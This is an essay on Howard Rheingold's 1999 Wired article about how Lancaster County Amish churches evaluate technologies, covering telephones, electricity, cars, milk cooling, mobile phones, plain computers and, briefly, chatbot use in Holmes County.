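# Howard Rheingold's "Look Who's Talking" (1999): how the Amish choose technology

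## Rheingold's article and its argument

*Look Who's Talking* is an article by the American writer Howard Rheingold about the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and the arrival of mobile phones among them. *Wired*, a magazine about digital technology, published it in January 1999. The Amish are a Christian people known for horse-drawn buggies, plain clothes and houses without mains electricity. Rheingold reported that they accept some machines, reject others and alter many, judging each by its effect on their life together, although outsiders commonly suppose that they refuse all modern machines. He thought that other Americans rarely discussed technology in this way and needed to do so much more. He also made a forecast about mobile phones that readers can now check. Writers on the governing of technology still use the Amish as an example.

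### The author

Rheingold, born in 1947, came to the subject as a computer enthusiast. In 1983 he talked Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto into hiring him to help its scientists write, largely so that he could use their machines. *Tools for Thought* (1985) described the people who invented personal computing, and *The Virtual Community* (1993) drew on his time in an early online forum, the WELL. In 1994 he became the first executive editor of HotWired, the online arm of *Wired*. Rheingold (1998) wrote in the *Institute of Noetic Sciences Review*, the quarterly of a Californian institute that studies consciousness, that he had quit because he wanted a community and HotWired was a publication. Electric Minds, the company he started instead, raised $2 million and closed in the summer of 1997.

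Rheingold had doubts about technology all along. In *Tools for Thought* he already wanted as many citizens as possible, not only experts, to help make decisions about computers. In a November 1995 column, *Technology criticism, ethics and you*, he told enthusiasts to look sceptically at what they were enthusiastic about.

By 1998 these doubts had become Rheingold's subject. His essay in the institute's quarterly shares a central passage with *Technology 101* (1998), which he wrote for the web as the first of a five-part series. There he says that we have no "good method" for deciding how to apply, and when not to apply, the powerful tools of science and rationality. He compares us to sixteenth-century thinkers who had no reliable method for understanding nature. Descartes, Bacon, Galileo and Newton then developed one, which was to doubt everything, gather evidence by experiment, and frame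 theories that predict the next result. Rheingold suggests that someone might find a comparable method for decisions about technology, but he does not expect to find it by himself. He asks for wider public discussion and warns against mistaking "thinking together" for a rush to a solution.

Rheingold drew on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argues that people sleepwalk through technical change because they believe tools are neutral. As a result, Winner says, engineers and firms build a new social order piece by piece, and hardly anyone disputes it. In the summer of 1998, Rheingold visited some Amish people, who do dispute it.

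### The Amish in outline

The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, religious radicals who baptised adults and were persecuted by both Catholics and Protestants. Jakob Ammann led a stricter group that broke away from the Swiss Anabaptists near the end of the seventeenth century, and his followers were farming in Lancaster County early in the eighteenth. The Amish divided again in the later nineteenth century, as the communication scholar Diane Umble recounts in *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003). Progressives built meeting houses, while traditionalists kept worshipping at home and driving buggies. The traditionalists are the Old Order Amish, Rheingold's main subject. The Old Order Amish, conservative Mennonites (who also descend from the Anabaptists) and some similar groups make up the Plain communities. The Amish call everybody else "English".

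The horse-and-buggy Amish of North America number 421,200 adults and children, about a third more than in 2017, according to *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from a research centre on Anabaptist groups at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. Nearly all the growth comes from large families whose children stay Amish.

Authority lies with the congregation, or church district, which has 20 to 30 neighbouring families in Rheingold's account and 20 to 40 households in Elizabethtown College's *Organization*. There is no national church above it. Districts with similar rules form more than forty looser groupings, each with its own practices. A bishop leads the district with two or three ministers and a deacon. All are unpaid men without theological training, and they usually serve for life. According to Elizabethtown College's *Leadership*, male and female members nominate candidates for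 a post, and each candidate picks up a hymnbook. One of the books has a slip of paper with a Bible verse inside its cover, and the Amish believe that God has chosen the man who finds it.

The Ordnung, German for "order", is a district's detailed and mostly unwritten body of rules on dress, leisure, machines and much else. Members vow at baptism to obey it, face excommunication if they break the vow, and reaffirm the rules twice a year before communion. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, Old Order members may not own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, or take electricity from public lines. The attitude behind the rules is Gelassenheit, roughly "yielding", which means giving up self-will to God, the church, elders and tradition. Rheingold says that until fairly recently, Amish teachers would even reprimand a pupil for raising a hand, because the gesture was too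 individualistic.

### The reporting

Rheingold toured the county with an acquaintance who had Amish contacts. Near the start of the article, he describes a woman they passed who was sitting alone in a kitchen garden, a hundred yards from her house, with a hand to her ear. She wore a long plain dress, an apron and a prayer bonnet. His guide remarked that an Amish woman sitting in a field like that was probably talking on a mobile phone. This was the guide's guess, and Rheingold does not report seeing a phone or speaking with the woman.

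Rheingold spoke with men who ran workshops. "Amos", a pseudonym, made furniture and sold it mostly to English customers. Rheingold first reached him through an answering machine in a phone shanty, a telephone shed in a neighbour's pasture. Amos's house had no telephone, radio, television or electrical appliance, but in his shop a diesel engine drove routers, mills and sanders through hydraulic lines. "Caleb", also a pseudonym, owned another workshop. He pulled a magazine interview with the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier from his filing cabinet, and agreed with some of Lanier's opinions. Moses Smucker, who allowed Rheingold to use his real name, ran a harness business in Churchtown. One harness on display cost $12,000, and upstairs a woman in plain dress sat at a personal computer. Rheingold also telephoned mobile phone shops until he found a merchant who had sold hundreds of handsets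 to Amish and Mennonite customers.

Two scholars supplied much of the article's interpretation. Donald Kraybill, a sociologist and then provost of nearby Messiah College, had written *The Riddle of Amish Culture*. Umble, who grew up in Lancaster County with family roots in the Plain communities, wrote *Holding the Line*, a history of the telephone among the Old Order Amish and Mennonites.

Rheingold's sample is narrow. Lancaster is one settlement, though among the largest, and the forty or so Amish groups differ in their rules. He quotes no bishop, although his account depends on what bishops ask and decide. He also quotes no Amish woman, and the two he describes are both using, or seem to be using, a modern device. Nobody in the article has left the church or been disciplined by it. He deliberately sought "boldly experimental" members of the Plain communities, and he could interview only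 those willing to talk to a reporter, which he says is almost a sin in their culture. Such people can explain well where the limits lie and how they change, but they know less about how the rules feel to a young wife on a farm or to someone whose request the church refused.

Some of Rheingold's history is also unreliable. He dates the church split over the telephone, which cost the Lancaster Amish a fifth of their members, to the 1920s. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* dates it to 1910, and Umble puts the Amish debate in 1909 and 1910. The error doesn't weaken his argument, but it is a reminder that he was writing as a visitor.

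### The argument

Rheingold wrote a travel story and never set out his premises in order. Put in order, they come to this:

1. The Amish are selective about technology and do not simply oppose it.
2. They select by asking what a tool will do to their community and to the character of the people who use it.
3. They apply this test through a discussion that goes on for years, among members as well as bishops.
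4. Other Americans have hardly any discussion of the sort.
5. They need many such discussions, because a society of mixed values will not settle on a single set of trade-offs.

Rheingold saw for himself that the Amish are selective about technology. Besides the diesel and hydraulics in Amos's shop, he lists disposable nappies, in-line skates and gas barbecues among the things they use, and he coins the word "techno-selectives" to describe the Amish. Little in the later literature contradicts this part of his argument.

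Rheingold's account of the test rests on what people told him. One Amish man, asked why he did not make life easier by putting a telephone in the house, said his people did not want to become the kind who break off a conversation at home to answer it. Kraybill likewise explained the barbecues on Amish porches by saying that they bring people together. Rheingold condenses these answers into one question, which he attributes to the bishops: does a thing "bring[s] us together" or draw us apart? Amos, however, gave him a different reason for refusing the public electricity supply. He said that the Bible teaches the Amish not to conform to the world and to keep separate from it, and that a power line would soon bring in radio and television. *Regulations* also derives the Ordnung from the biblical principle of separation. The test therefore concerns both closeness within the group and distance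 from everyone outside it. Rheingold reports both, but the lesson he draws for his readers is about closeness, which secular Americans can also value, though hardly any of his readers would want the distance.

Rheingold describes no church meeting, so his account of the Amish deciding by discussion again rests on what he heard. He presents the process as consensual, with members trying things out and bishops ruling late. Smucker, however, recalled that telephones came into Amish businesses by "popular disobedience" and that the bishops did not stop them. Deliberation and tolerated rule-breaking may both have played a part, and Rheingold could hardly have distinguished them in one summer's visit.

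Rheingold gives even less evidence about the English, as the Amish call outsiders. He offers no survey and does not look at legislatures, regulators or the courts, where Americans do argue about machines. He relies on his own experience, Winner's picture of the sleepwalkers, and pointed questions about pagers at the dinner table and who gains from call waiting. Many readers in 1999 probably recognised themselves. His claim about the whole country is an impression, but a plausible one if he means discussion of how a device affects a household's manners and attention, which no regulator oversees.

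Rheingold's closing recommendation is a value judgement, and it is more modest than the hope he began with. Early in the article he asks what would happen if modern Americans could agree on criteria for accepting technology, as the Amish have. By the last paragraphs he has given up on agreement and asks for many conversations among people whose values differ. Between these passages, he describes his encounter with Amish authority, which he found alien. He calls the communities "authoritarian" and says their process aims at constant submission to the judgement of one's peers. An Amish discussion can end in a rule because everyone in it has vowed to obey the church. Rheingold wants people to hold such discussions without that vow, but he does not say how they would reach a decision.

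In an aside about the internet, Rheingold writes that its early users had a kind of Ordnung, unwritten norms of cooperation and sharing that they taught to each newcomer. Then tens of millions of people arrived too quickly for the old-timers to teach them all, and the internet came to resemble the culture around it. The Amish have also grown quickly, but almost entirely through children whom they bring up in the rules.

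### What Caleb said

Caleb gave Rheingold reason to think that the main issue is ideas, not devices. In Rheingold's paraphrase, the Amish fear absorbing the ideas that progress and new technologies are usually beneficial, that individuality is precious, and that the goal of life is to get ahead. They are not worried about becoming people who use a lot of technology, or even people without religion. Elizabethtown College's *Communal Values* supports the point about individualism, which it treats as the opposite of Gelassenheit and as the point on which Amish society differs most from the surrounding culture.

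Umble found old advertisements in Lancaster County that illustrate this point. One telephone company promised rural customers that a telephone at home would give them "a social distinction in the country". Another advertisement said that the old order of things had passed, and that to be modern was to have a Bell telephone. A family that took a telephone on those terms was accepting a view of the good life as well as a useful tool. This helps explain why the Amish can accept a loud diesel engine in the workshop but balk at a telephone in the kitchen.

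It also makes their example harder for outsiders to follow. Rheingold says he regards individuality as a fundamental value and "an art form". At home he wore garish shirts and hand-painted shoes, but he bought a plain blue work shirt for the trip to avoid standing out. He admired how carefully the Amish choose technology, though they take that care partly to avoid becoming people like him. A non-Amish reader who prizes self-expression and advancement can ask the Amish question about a new device but will reach different answers, and Caleb would presumably think the main point was already lost. But Caleb also told Rheingold that the telephone "invades who you are", and he thought this was happening to everyone, not just the Amish.

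### What Rheingold took home

Rheingold made small changes in his own house and did not give up any devices. His family chose a service that sent a second caller to voicemail instead of call waiting, because they had found that the interruption annoyed both people on the other end. He made a point of breaking off from online arguments, however absorbing, when someone in the room tried to talk to him. He also came to believe that talking face to face should take priority over mobile phone calls and email. These are rules about who gets attention first. A household could adopt them because, like an Amish district, it is small and its members want roughly the same things from one another.

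Rheingold writes that he never expected the Amish to supply "precise philosophical yardsticks" for the use of technological power. He was drawn to "their long conversation with their tools". This is less than the method he had called for in his 1998 essay, and he does not say whether he still hoped for one. He ends by asking how he and his readers would use their tools if they decided that community came first. The wording follows a passage he had just quoted from Umble, who says that for the Old Order groups "community comes first", but Rheingold poses as a hypothetical a decision that those groups had made long ago.

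## How Amish churches decide about a technology

Rheingold says the Amish have "an elaborate system" for evaluating tools. Scholars of the Amish describe most of the same steps but give ordinary members a larger part in the decision than he does. Churches have also been less systematic than his phrase suggests. They banned some machines before anyone had tried them and allowed others only after years of rule-breaking.

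### From first use to a ruling

The process usually starts with one person who does something new. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher at Arizona State University, gave the news site Quartz the example of a man who is fed up with axes and starts using a chainsaw. No rule forbids it, because the question has never come up, though his neighbours may give him stern looks. In Rheingold's account, others then try it and word spreads about what daily use is like. People start to talk if members visit each other less, if a household comes to depend on the outside world, or if the owner seems to have raised himself above his neighbours, and eventually the bishops hear about it.

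The question can then come before the whole district. Each spring and autumn, baptised members meet at Council Church to review the Ordnung, confess faults and settle quarrels. Communion follows two weeks later, but only if the church is in harmony, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*. A serious dispute over a machine can delay the church's most important service, which gives both sides a reason to yield or postpone the question.

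A church can forbid a technology, allow it, allow it with conditions or make no ruling. Many technologies get no ruling because, as the historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), the formal discussion mostly reaffirms old customs. This leaves members room to experiment where no custom exists. For example, a district might renew its ban on telephones in the house without saying how far from the house a telephone must be. A member who experiments where the rules are unclear may continue for months or years before the church tells him to pull back, or the church may gradually accept what he is doing.

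Churches vary widely in how long they take to decide. According to *Telephones and What is Good for Us*, one church met repeatedly over a summer before deciding against telephones, while Rheingold says that rulings can take decades. Some of the delay is deliberate. Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013) describes Ben, a Lancaster deli owner who kept his accounts with pencil and paper and longed for bookkeeping software. He planned to follow the advice to be neither the first nor the last in the neighbourhood to adopt something. Where most people follow that advice, whether a technology spreads depends largely on the few willing to try it first.

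### Who has a voice

Rheingold writes that what the bishops say is binding, but Nolt says that a bishop cannot decide for the church and that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop does manage the agenda of members' meetings. He can slow a change by delaying formal approval, or help it along by ignoring what people are already doing. Nolt also mentions anecdotal evidence that women's opinions have sometimes been decisive, which Rheingold's article does not mention. Teenagers who have not been baptised cannot vote, and the church does not hold them to its rules.

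Leaders also influence decisions outside the meetings. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, by the communication scholar Lindsay Ems, draws on three years of fieldwork and interviews with about 30 influential Amish people. She found that ministers and bishops held and prompted conversations, some of them private, that could sway opinion before any rule existed. Kraybill summarized the process for Michigan Public as running from the ground up, with leaders determining in the end what is acceptable. This is compatible with a members' vote if leaders choose when to hold it and have already persuaded most members.

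### The telephone

Some Amish families in Lancaster County put telephones in their homes in the early 1900s, and the church had them disconnected in 1910. According to Nolt, the church objected that a telephone strips away the dress, gestures and silences that give a conversation its context. Umble adds that Old Order talk centred on the home, through worship, work and visiting, and that the telephone threatened to turn it outwards. The church banned telephones from the house, but people still needed to reach a doctor. Groups of families therefore put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, where members could make calls without receiving any at home.

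Business owners kept testing the telephone ban. Kollmorgen (1942), in *The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania*, reports on four months that he and his sister spent in the community in 1940 for the US Department of Agriculture. He heard of one man who had kept a telephone in an outdoor toilet near his feed mill until the church disciplined him. The owner of a limestone quarry kept a telephone in a shack near his office, listed under a helper's name. Changing the listing to the owner's name caused serious trouble, although the church had not excommunicated him.

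Moses Smucker told Rheingold that when he opened his harness shop in 1970, even a business was not supposed to have a telephone in the building. The "popular disobedience" he described came later. Rheingold praises the deliberation behind the rule that allows telephones at work and bans them at home. The home ban came from a church decision, but the business exception seems to have grown out of decades of violations that the bishops eventually let stand. Some owners still accept a good deal of inconvenience. Nolt found advertisements in which owners told customers to call between 6:30 and 7:00 in the morning, when they would be standing beside an outdoor telephone.

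Amish people tell a story about how the ban on home telephones began. In Smucker's version, a woman on a party line, shared by several households, overheard two others gossiping about her. She objected, and the bishops met and banned telephones from homes. Rheingold heard the same story from several people and reports that Umble had traced it to a 1986 memoir by an Old Order man born in 1897. He would have been about thirteen at the time of the quarrel and nearly ninety when he described it. Invention & Technology quotes what appears to be the same account. In that account, the quarrel "made quite a stink" and came before the church, the bishops and ministers decided against telephones, and some members refused to give theirs up and formed a separate church. The account's writer supposes there were other issues too.

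Smucker's version leaves out the refusal and the other issues. The quarrel may well have happened, but one old man's recollection isn't enough to show that it decided the matter. Umble told Rheingold that anecdotes carry great weight in Amish decisions generally. Anecdotes are useful because they show harm to a person everybody knows, but one quarrel is poor evidence of how telephones affect a whole district.

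The Old Order Mennonites of the same county had similar fears but adopted a different rule. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones. Invention & Technology recounts that in 1907 the eldest and most conservative deacon in his district begged him to avoid a split, and Martin let lay members keep their telephones but denied them to the clergy. The Amish leaders held firm and lost a fifth of their members. Asking whether a technology brings people together could not settle the matter by itself, because both the telephone and the ban could divide people. Rheingold quotes Umble's related point that the telephone lets members of the community keep in touch but also separates them from one another.

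### Electricity

Amos feared that a power line would soon bring radio and television. In Nolt's more general version of this worry, a house with public electricity in every room is ready for any device, so the family has in effect agreed to them all in advance. The Amish prefer to decide first whether a device is worth having and then find a way to power it, using batteries for clocks, naphtha gas for lamps and propane for refrigerators.

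Amos powered certain tools from a bank of 12-volt batteries, which he charged with a diesel generator, and used a converter to turn their output into ordinary 110-volt current. The batteries ran down, and he had to haul the diesel from town by buggy. He told Rheingold that this was a way of controlling how much electricity people used. Many workshops avoid electricity by running their tools on compressed air from a diesel-powered system. A minister quoted by Peaceful Societies, a website at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, joked that nobody Amish had yet worked out how to "run a television with an air compressor". Converters, also called inverters, lack this safeguard because the current that runs a cash register will also run a television. Bishops have generally allowed them in shops anyway, according to MIT Technology Review, and have to trust members not to plug in anything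 else.

The ban on electric lights and motors is older than these arguments about sockets. Kollmorgen says that the Lancaster Amish adopted it when rural power lines were unknown and farm electricity seemed a remote prospect, so they gave up almost nothing. By 1940 power lines crossed the whole area, neighbouring farmers were using electricity in their poultry barns and milk houses, and some young Amish farmers wanted more of it. A few members had hidden battery-powered light sockets. The church kept its rule even though members now had to give up much more, but it cannot originally have based the rule on seeing what power lines did to Amish families.

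### The car

Old Order members may not own or drive cars, but they may pay an outsider to drive them. In 1940 the Lancaster church allowed this for special trips and emergencies but forbade it for pleasure. Hiring a driver costs money and takes planning, so people travel less than they would if they owned cars.

The ban stems from several fears. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) gives the usual one, that cars would pull the community apart by weakening local ties. Parents whom Kollmorgen met worried about their children. A young man who took a buggy to a pool hall would soon be found out, because ministers and parents used the same roads. The ban is also meant to preserve equality. Buggies look much alike and all go at about 10 or 12 miles an hour, while a car lets its owner show off.

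Nolt finds it consistent for the Amish to ride in cars while refusing to own them, though outsiders often think it hypocritical. In 1940 some non-Amish farmers resented being asked for lifts by people whose church condemned the car. Nolt's explanation is that the Amish mainly want to limit individual independence. A person who gives up ownership also gives up control and has to rely on somebody else. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper can lease a building with electric lights that she would not install at home, and an Amish partner can share in a business that operates well outside the Ordnung, as long as outsiders hold 51 per cent.

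Rheingold says the bishops judged the car in the 1960s. This is at least a generation too late, since Kollmorgen reports that the Lancaster Amish banned cars when they first came on the market. Rheingold may have been thinking of the New Order Amish, who separated in 1966. They allow tractors in the fields, but they too forbid members to own cars.

Rheingold writes that the Amish reached their verdict on the car "over time", after they had felt its effects, but when they banned it, cars were expensive, unreliable and mostly a luxury. As cars improved, the case against them changed, and the worry about young people became more prominent. Something similar happened with tractors. The Amish had argued that tractors packed down the soil and could not reach the corners of small fields. By 1940 better tractors had made many of these arguments obsolete, but the ban on using them for field work remained.

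Kollmorgen also offers some evidence that the car ban had the effect its defenders wanted. Plain groups that accepted cars tended to sell their expensive land and move to the edge of the settlement or beyond, while those with buggies stayed or moved towards its centre. The groups that chose cars were more liberal to begin with, so the car may not explain the whole difference. He also describes how several Old Order Mennonite groups had relaxed their rules in stages since the First World War. They first allowed undecorated open cars, never to be used for pleasure, then closed cars with the nickel trim painted black, and ended up driving much like everybody else. An Amish bishop could reasonably conclude that a partial rule about cars would not last, though one such rule, which allows members to hire cars but not own them, has lasted for more than eighty years.

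Travelling by horse and buggy had considerable drawbacks. Relatives at opposite ends of the Lancaster settlement lived 20 to 25 miles apart. A young man who travelled a lot on the new hard roads could ruin a fast horse in 12 to 18 months, and a replacement generally cost $100 to $200. Speeding cars had also killed several people in buggies.

### Milk

Pennsylvania refused to certify Amish milk unless farmers stirred it mechanically and refrigerated it. Wetmore told Quartz that such rules arrived in the 1960s and 1970s and also required daily delivery. Some Amish communities left the non-Amish milk trade and made cheese instead. Others cared too much about dairy farming to give it up, so they built propane cooling systems that didn't connect to the electric grid. To keep their day of rest, they arranged for wholesalers to collect the milk on Saturday morning and again on Saturday night.

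The dairies that stayed in the trade had to rank their commitments, putting Sunday first, farming second and the old way of cooling milk last. Rheingold's question about bringing people together has little bearing on that ranking, unless one counts the families who might have had to leave farming. The compromise is now routine in Lancaster. Amish America's *The Amish Dairy* describes barns with tanks that cool and stir the milk, and collection on any day but Sunday. Lancaster farmers may also use milking machines, which a few were already running on small petrol engines in 1940.

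### Values, bargains and hindsight

Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, argues that the Amish want each tool to reinforce their tradition and religion as well as conform to them. They choose tools that promote humility, equality and simplicity, and they keep some tools because these set them apart from the English. This second motive helps explain why a church can accept a new milk tank much more easily than a new vehicle. Few outsiders ever see the tank, but everybody on the road can see that the people in a buggy are Amish.

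The values also show in where a church limits technology, with the strictest rules where children are growing up. Nolt finds the tightest limits in schools, most of which have little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump. Homes have somewhat more technology, and barns and shops have more still. Builders working for outsiders at a distant site may use tools that their church would forbid in a workshop at home.

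Kraybill, as Ems (2014) summarises him in *Amish Workarounds*, holds that the Amish both resist modern life and negotiate with it, and that their odd-looking rules are compromises made in order to survive. Milk is a good example. Ems questions the scale from traditional to modern that she finds in his account, because a new device does not always make its owner more modern. She cites a study of an Iowa shopkeeper who had a petrol-powered refrigerator and a solar-powered cash register. He had gone into retail to work near his home, and the machines made that possible.

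Wetmore also told Quartz that "the Amish use us as an experiment", watching what a technology does to the English before they decide. When he asked an Amish man about cars, the man told him to look at what they had done to English society and asked whether he knew his neighbours' names. Wetmore admitted he did not. Such effects are a good reason to keep a ban on cars, but they cannot be why the Amish imposed one when cars had only just appeared. Telephones in workshops fit the sequence of trial, observation and ruling fairly well, but the Amish ruled on cars and public electricity first and have since defended those rulings with what they saw among the English.

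### Why there is no single Amish policy

Nolt counted nearly 2,200 church districts in 2015, and each makes its own rules. Districts still watch one another's rules, because ministers preach in other districts and members marry into them only if the rules are similar. A church that changes much faster than its neighbours risks losing those ties. Even so, rules vary widely. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York, for example, will not speak into a telephone and ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them.

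Every Old Order church forbids its members to own cars, but this unanimity is partly a matter of definition. Most scholars count a group as Amish only if it has such a ban, and Wetmore says that a community ceases to be Amish once it accepts the car or the television. Rheingold uses "Amish" more loosely and includes the Beachy Amish, who have cars and public electricity.

Members who cannot agree sometimes split, and these divisions are often as much about church discipline as about machines. Jakob Ammann's quarrel with the other Anabaptists in 1693 was largely about shunning, the social avoidance of people whom the church has expelled. Ammann lived in Switzerland and Alsace, and the first wave of Amish emigration began only around 1717, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project. Rheingold wrongly says that Ammann moved to the New World after the quarrel and that his group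 was farming in Lancaster County in 1710. The early arrivals went past Lancaster to the frontier in Berks County. Kollmorgen dates their move onto the Lancaster plain to the middle of the eighteenth century, with some families retreating from Indian raids that began in 1757.

The Lancaster split of 1910, which Rheingold attributes mainly to the telephone, was also about shunning. The people who left objected to shunning anyone who moved to a more liberal Amish church. Their descendants give this as the main cause, while the Old Order side remembers the telephone as the cause. Rheingold's mistaken date for the Lancaster split may come from a different split, in Somerset County, Pennsylvania, in 1927. There the stricter half of Bishop Moses Beachy's congregation left because he was too lenient about shunning. Yoder (1987) records in *Beachy, Moses M. (1874-1946)* that those who remained had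 approved cars, electricity and telephones within two years. Beachy's congregation and one in Lancaster then led a new fellowship, so the two splits are easy to confuse.

In northern Indiana in the 1980s, most Amish church members wanted kerosene refrigerators, but some church leaders opposed them. Ems summarises a study by Dachang Cong, who found that many churches accepted the refrigerators after much conflict, during which one conservative bishop lost his position. Cong concluded that the decision had kept most of the community together. A small group who could not accept it moved to southern Michigan and formed a stricter church.

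## What happened to mobile phones, the internet and AI

The mobile phones that Rheingold asked about in Lancaster were small enough to hide, unlike the kerosene refrigerators that Indiana churches had fought over, which any visitor to the kitchen could see. He predicted that the bishops would not approve mobile phones for personal use, but he found that many people already had them without approval. One merchant had sold hundreds to Plain customers. Some owners left their phones overnight with English neighbours, which kept the telephone out of the house much as a phone shanty did.

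### The missing wire

Umble told Rheingold that the new phones would be hard to govern because neighbours can't see a phone in a pocket. An ordinary telephone needed a wire, so they could see which houses had one. Even the quarry owner with the disguised listing had a line running to his shack. If neighbours don't notice the new phones, they won't discuss them, and a church may still be debating whether to allow a device that many of its members already carry.

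Kraybill said that the Amish ask what a device does now and also where allowing it will lead. In 1998 a mobile phone did little except make calls, so the second question could have sounded overcautious. Within about ten years, mobile phones also had cameras, text messaging and internet access.

### From building sites to pockets

According to Nolt, Amish builders began trying mobile phones in the early 1990s because they worked in new housing developments that had no telephone lines yet. Their churches already accepted telephones for business, and one Amish man told Nolt that mobile phones "kind of became 'okay 2.0'". Supporters pointed out that the phones were work tools, stayed away from the house and could serve several subcontractors on one site. Churches had set much the same conditions for ordinary telephones. Nolt thinks much of the Amish world would probably have gradually accepted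 mobile phones if they had remained simple telephones.

Fast internet access on mobile phones changed the debate after 2007. Churches already had a taboo on the internet, which they associated with television, films and video games, and now a builder could bring it home in his pocket every evening. The recession of 2009 then made competition for customers fiercer, so business owners felt they needed the phones more just as objections to them grew stronger.

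Many Amish people in Lancaster, especially business owners, had mobile phones by the time of a local newspaper report described in Amish America's *Here comes Bishop Yoder…call me back later!* Yet an Amish man in the report said he knew of no church district in Lancaster that allowed them, and a spokesman for the bishops wondered whether some members still respected church authority as they should.

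By 2014 many Amish teenagers in Lancaster and a good number of their parents had phones. Some parents asked a businessman who had given up his own phone to speak to the young people about the dangers. As Nolt reports the talk, the man conceded that the internet contained nothing people had not known for thousands of years, but said that a phone put all of it in one pocket, where bad habits could grow in private. He thought it was useless just to tell his listeners to make good choices, because he believed nobody can do so consistently alone. This is a religious version of Umble's point about the wire. The Amish rely on one another to judge what is right, and they can't help one another with choices made in private.

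Practice elsewhere varied widely. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, mobile phones had been fairly common for at least a decade by 2015, while in large parts of the Amish world nobody had ever used one. A small church in Stevensville, Montana, has put its rules in writing, which is unusual. The rules allow basic mobile phones where work requires them, and word processors without an internet connection, but no computers, according to Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules* (2024).

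Most of what scholars and reporters know about Amish phone use comes from men who run businesses. In *Mobile internet is worse than the internet; it can destroy our community*, Neriya-Ben Shahar (2019) instead studied Old Order women through observation, interviews and a survey. Most of them did not use mobile phones. They rejected smartphones, which they thought distracted people from family and friends. So even if Rheingold's guide guessed correctly that the woman in the garden was on the phone, she was probably not typical.

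Nolt visited church districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had given up their mobile phones for a box that carries calls over the air to an old-fashioned cordless handset. The box can run on a battery and be taken to a building site, but it cannot handle texts, video or data. Members accepted that these phones might end up in houses more easily than mobile phones had. But the equipment was too bulky to hide, and they could decide about telephones without also deciding about the internet.

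### Machines with parts left out

On her first day of fieldwork in Indiana in 2012, Ems heard about a similar device, the black-box phone. About 100 construction crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls on the road, but several ministers wanted members to give up the mobile phones they had bought. The black-box phone is a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. It draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The one Ems saw was in a plywood box so a crew could carry it to work and share it.

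The plain computer is the office equivalent of the black-box phone. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite in Lancaster County, brought out the first one in the mid-2000s, after manufacturers had stopped making word processors. He explained its design to the Philadelphia Inquirer in *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026). It runs on Linux, a free operating system, and has programs for writing, spreadsheets, technical drawing and accounts, but buyers cannot add anything. Hoover said that his children would find uses for an ordinary computer that he had "no idea of", and that fifty households with ordinary computers would have fifty different systems. His machines are all alike, so parents who understand one know what the others can do.

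| Device | Feature | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box phone | Voice calls only | Private text messages, which ministers feared could lead to affairs |
| Black-box phone | No internet | Pornography and other unfiltered material |
| Black-box phone | Too bulky for a pocket | Secret use, and calls at all hours |
| Black-box phone | One phone for a whole crew | Conversations that nobody else can hear |
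| Plain computer | No modem or internet connection | Ties to the outside world and its media |
| Plain computer | No games, music or photographs | Use for amusement |
| Plain computer | No added programs | Uses that parents do not know about |

In an earlier conference paper, *Critical Making*, Ems says that Amish users value inconvenience because it slows down anyone tempted to misuse a device. She describes a furniture maker whose dealers had moved their ordering online. He subscribed to a service that turned their emails into faxes and his faxes into emails, so he kept them as customers without having an email program or a web browser.

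Ministers hoped that the black-box phone would make personal mobile phones unnecessary, but Ems doesn't say how many people gave theirs up. Hoover sells about 400 of his machines a year and guesses that a few thousand are in use. Some communities banned them for being too much like real computers. More often, he says, communities started with his machine, grew impatient with its limits, built their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world".

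Kraybill's question about permission was meant to catch this kind of drift. Hoover intended his machine as a stopping point, but for some communities it became a step towards the internet. He would probably answer that the alternative was worse. He fears that without a tool like it, small Amish and Mennonite firms would close and their owners would end up in big factories, surrounded all day by outsiders. He also admits that he and the businesspeople he consulted never asked the church for permission, which he now thinks was probably a mistake.

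### Controls outside the Ordnung

Ems found three informal controls alongside the written or remembered rules. Leaders and parents teach the proper use of a device, members copy older arrangements when a new device comes along, and proper use becomes a mark of being Amish. Teaching matters most as children become teenagers. One businessman told her that the young must learn "the why" of what they may not do. The link between proper use and Amish identity helps sell plain computers, and makers advertise some of these as not looking like computers.

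One Amish construction company adapted an older arrangement to computers. Noah, a minister and part-owner, discovered that the firm had lost $200,000 by underpricing its goods and decided it needed computers. Ministers have to set an example, so a partner called Dan bought them. Then Dan's father, a bishop who also worked there, told the two men that they couldn't go on like this. They gave the computers to an outside supplier on a handshake but kept them on the employees' desks. Noah's precedent was the rule that the Amish may ride in cars but not own them.

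The original arrangement worked largely because every hired ride involved cost and trouble, and the copy lost much of that. The supplier could in theory take the computers away from Noah's company, but Noah did not expect him to, and they were available all day. Noah told Ems that he found the arrangement a little silly and felt guilty about using the machines. She suggested that the guilt might be useful as a reminder to limit his use, and he agreed that this was possible.

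Other firms satisfied their churches by bringing in outsiders. One sold used machine parts on an auction site and had about $1.9 million in sales a year. Its church objected when it moved online, and the owner got approval after taking on two non-Amish investors. A printer who served Amish customers told Ems about a bishop who had once quit a merchants' association because it listed its members on the internet. Some 20 years later the bishop's business had a website, apparently through a son who was not Amish.

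Noah kept his computers in offices at the back of his shop, out of customers' sight. His internet signal came from an antenna on top of a silo on an Amish farm. Everyone in the area could see the antenna, but only employees of Noah's company knew that it subscribed. Umble's telephone wire, by contrast, had shown the neighbours exactly which house was connected.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

The journalist Erik German visited Holmes County, Ohio, for New York Magazine and found Amish people using ChatGPT. His article, *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), centres on the Wengerds, an Old Order family. Their church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and internet access through a religious filter. Daniel Wengerd, a minister who took part in those decisions, used a chatbot to help write a Valentine's note to his wife. She suspected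 he had not written it because it was so eloquent.

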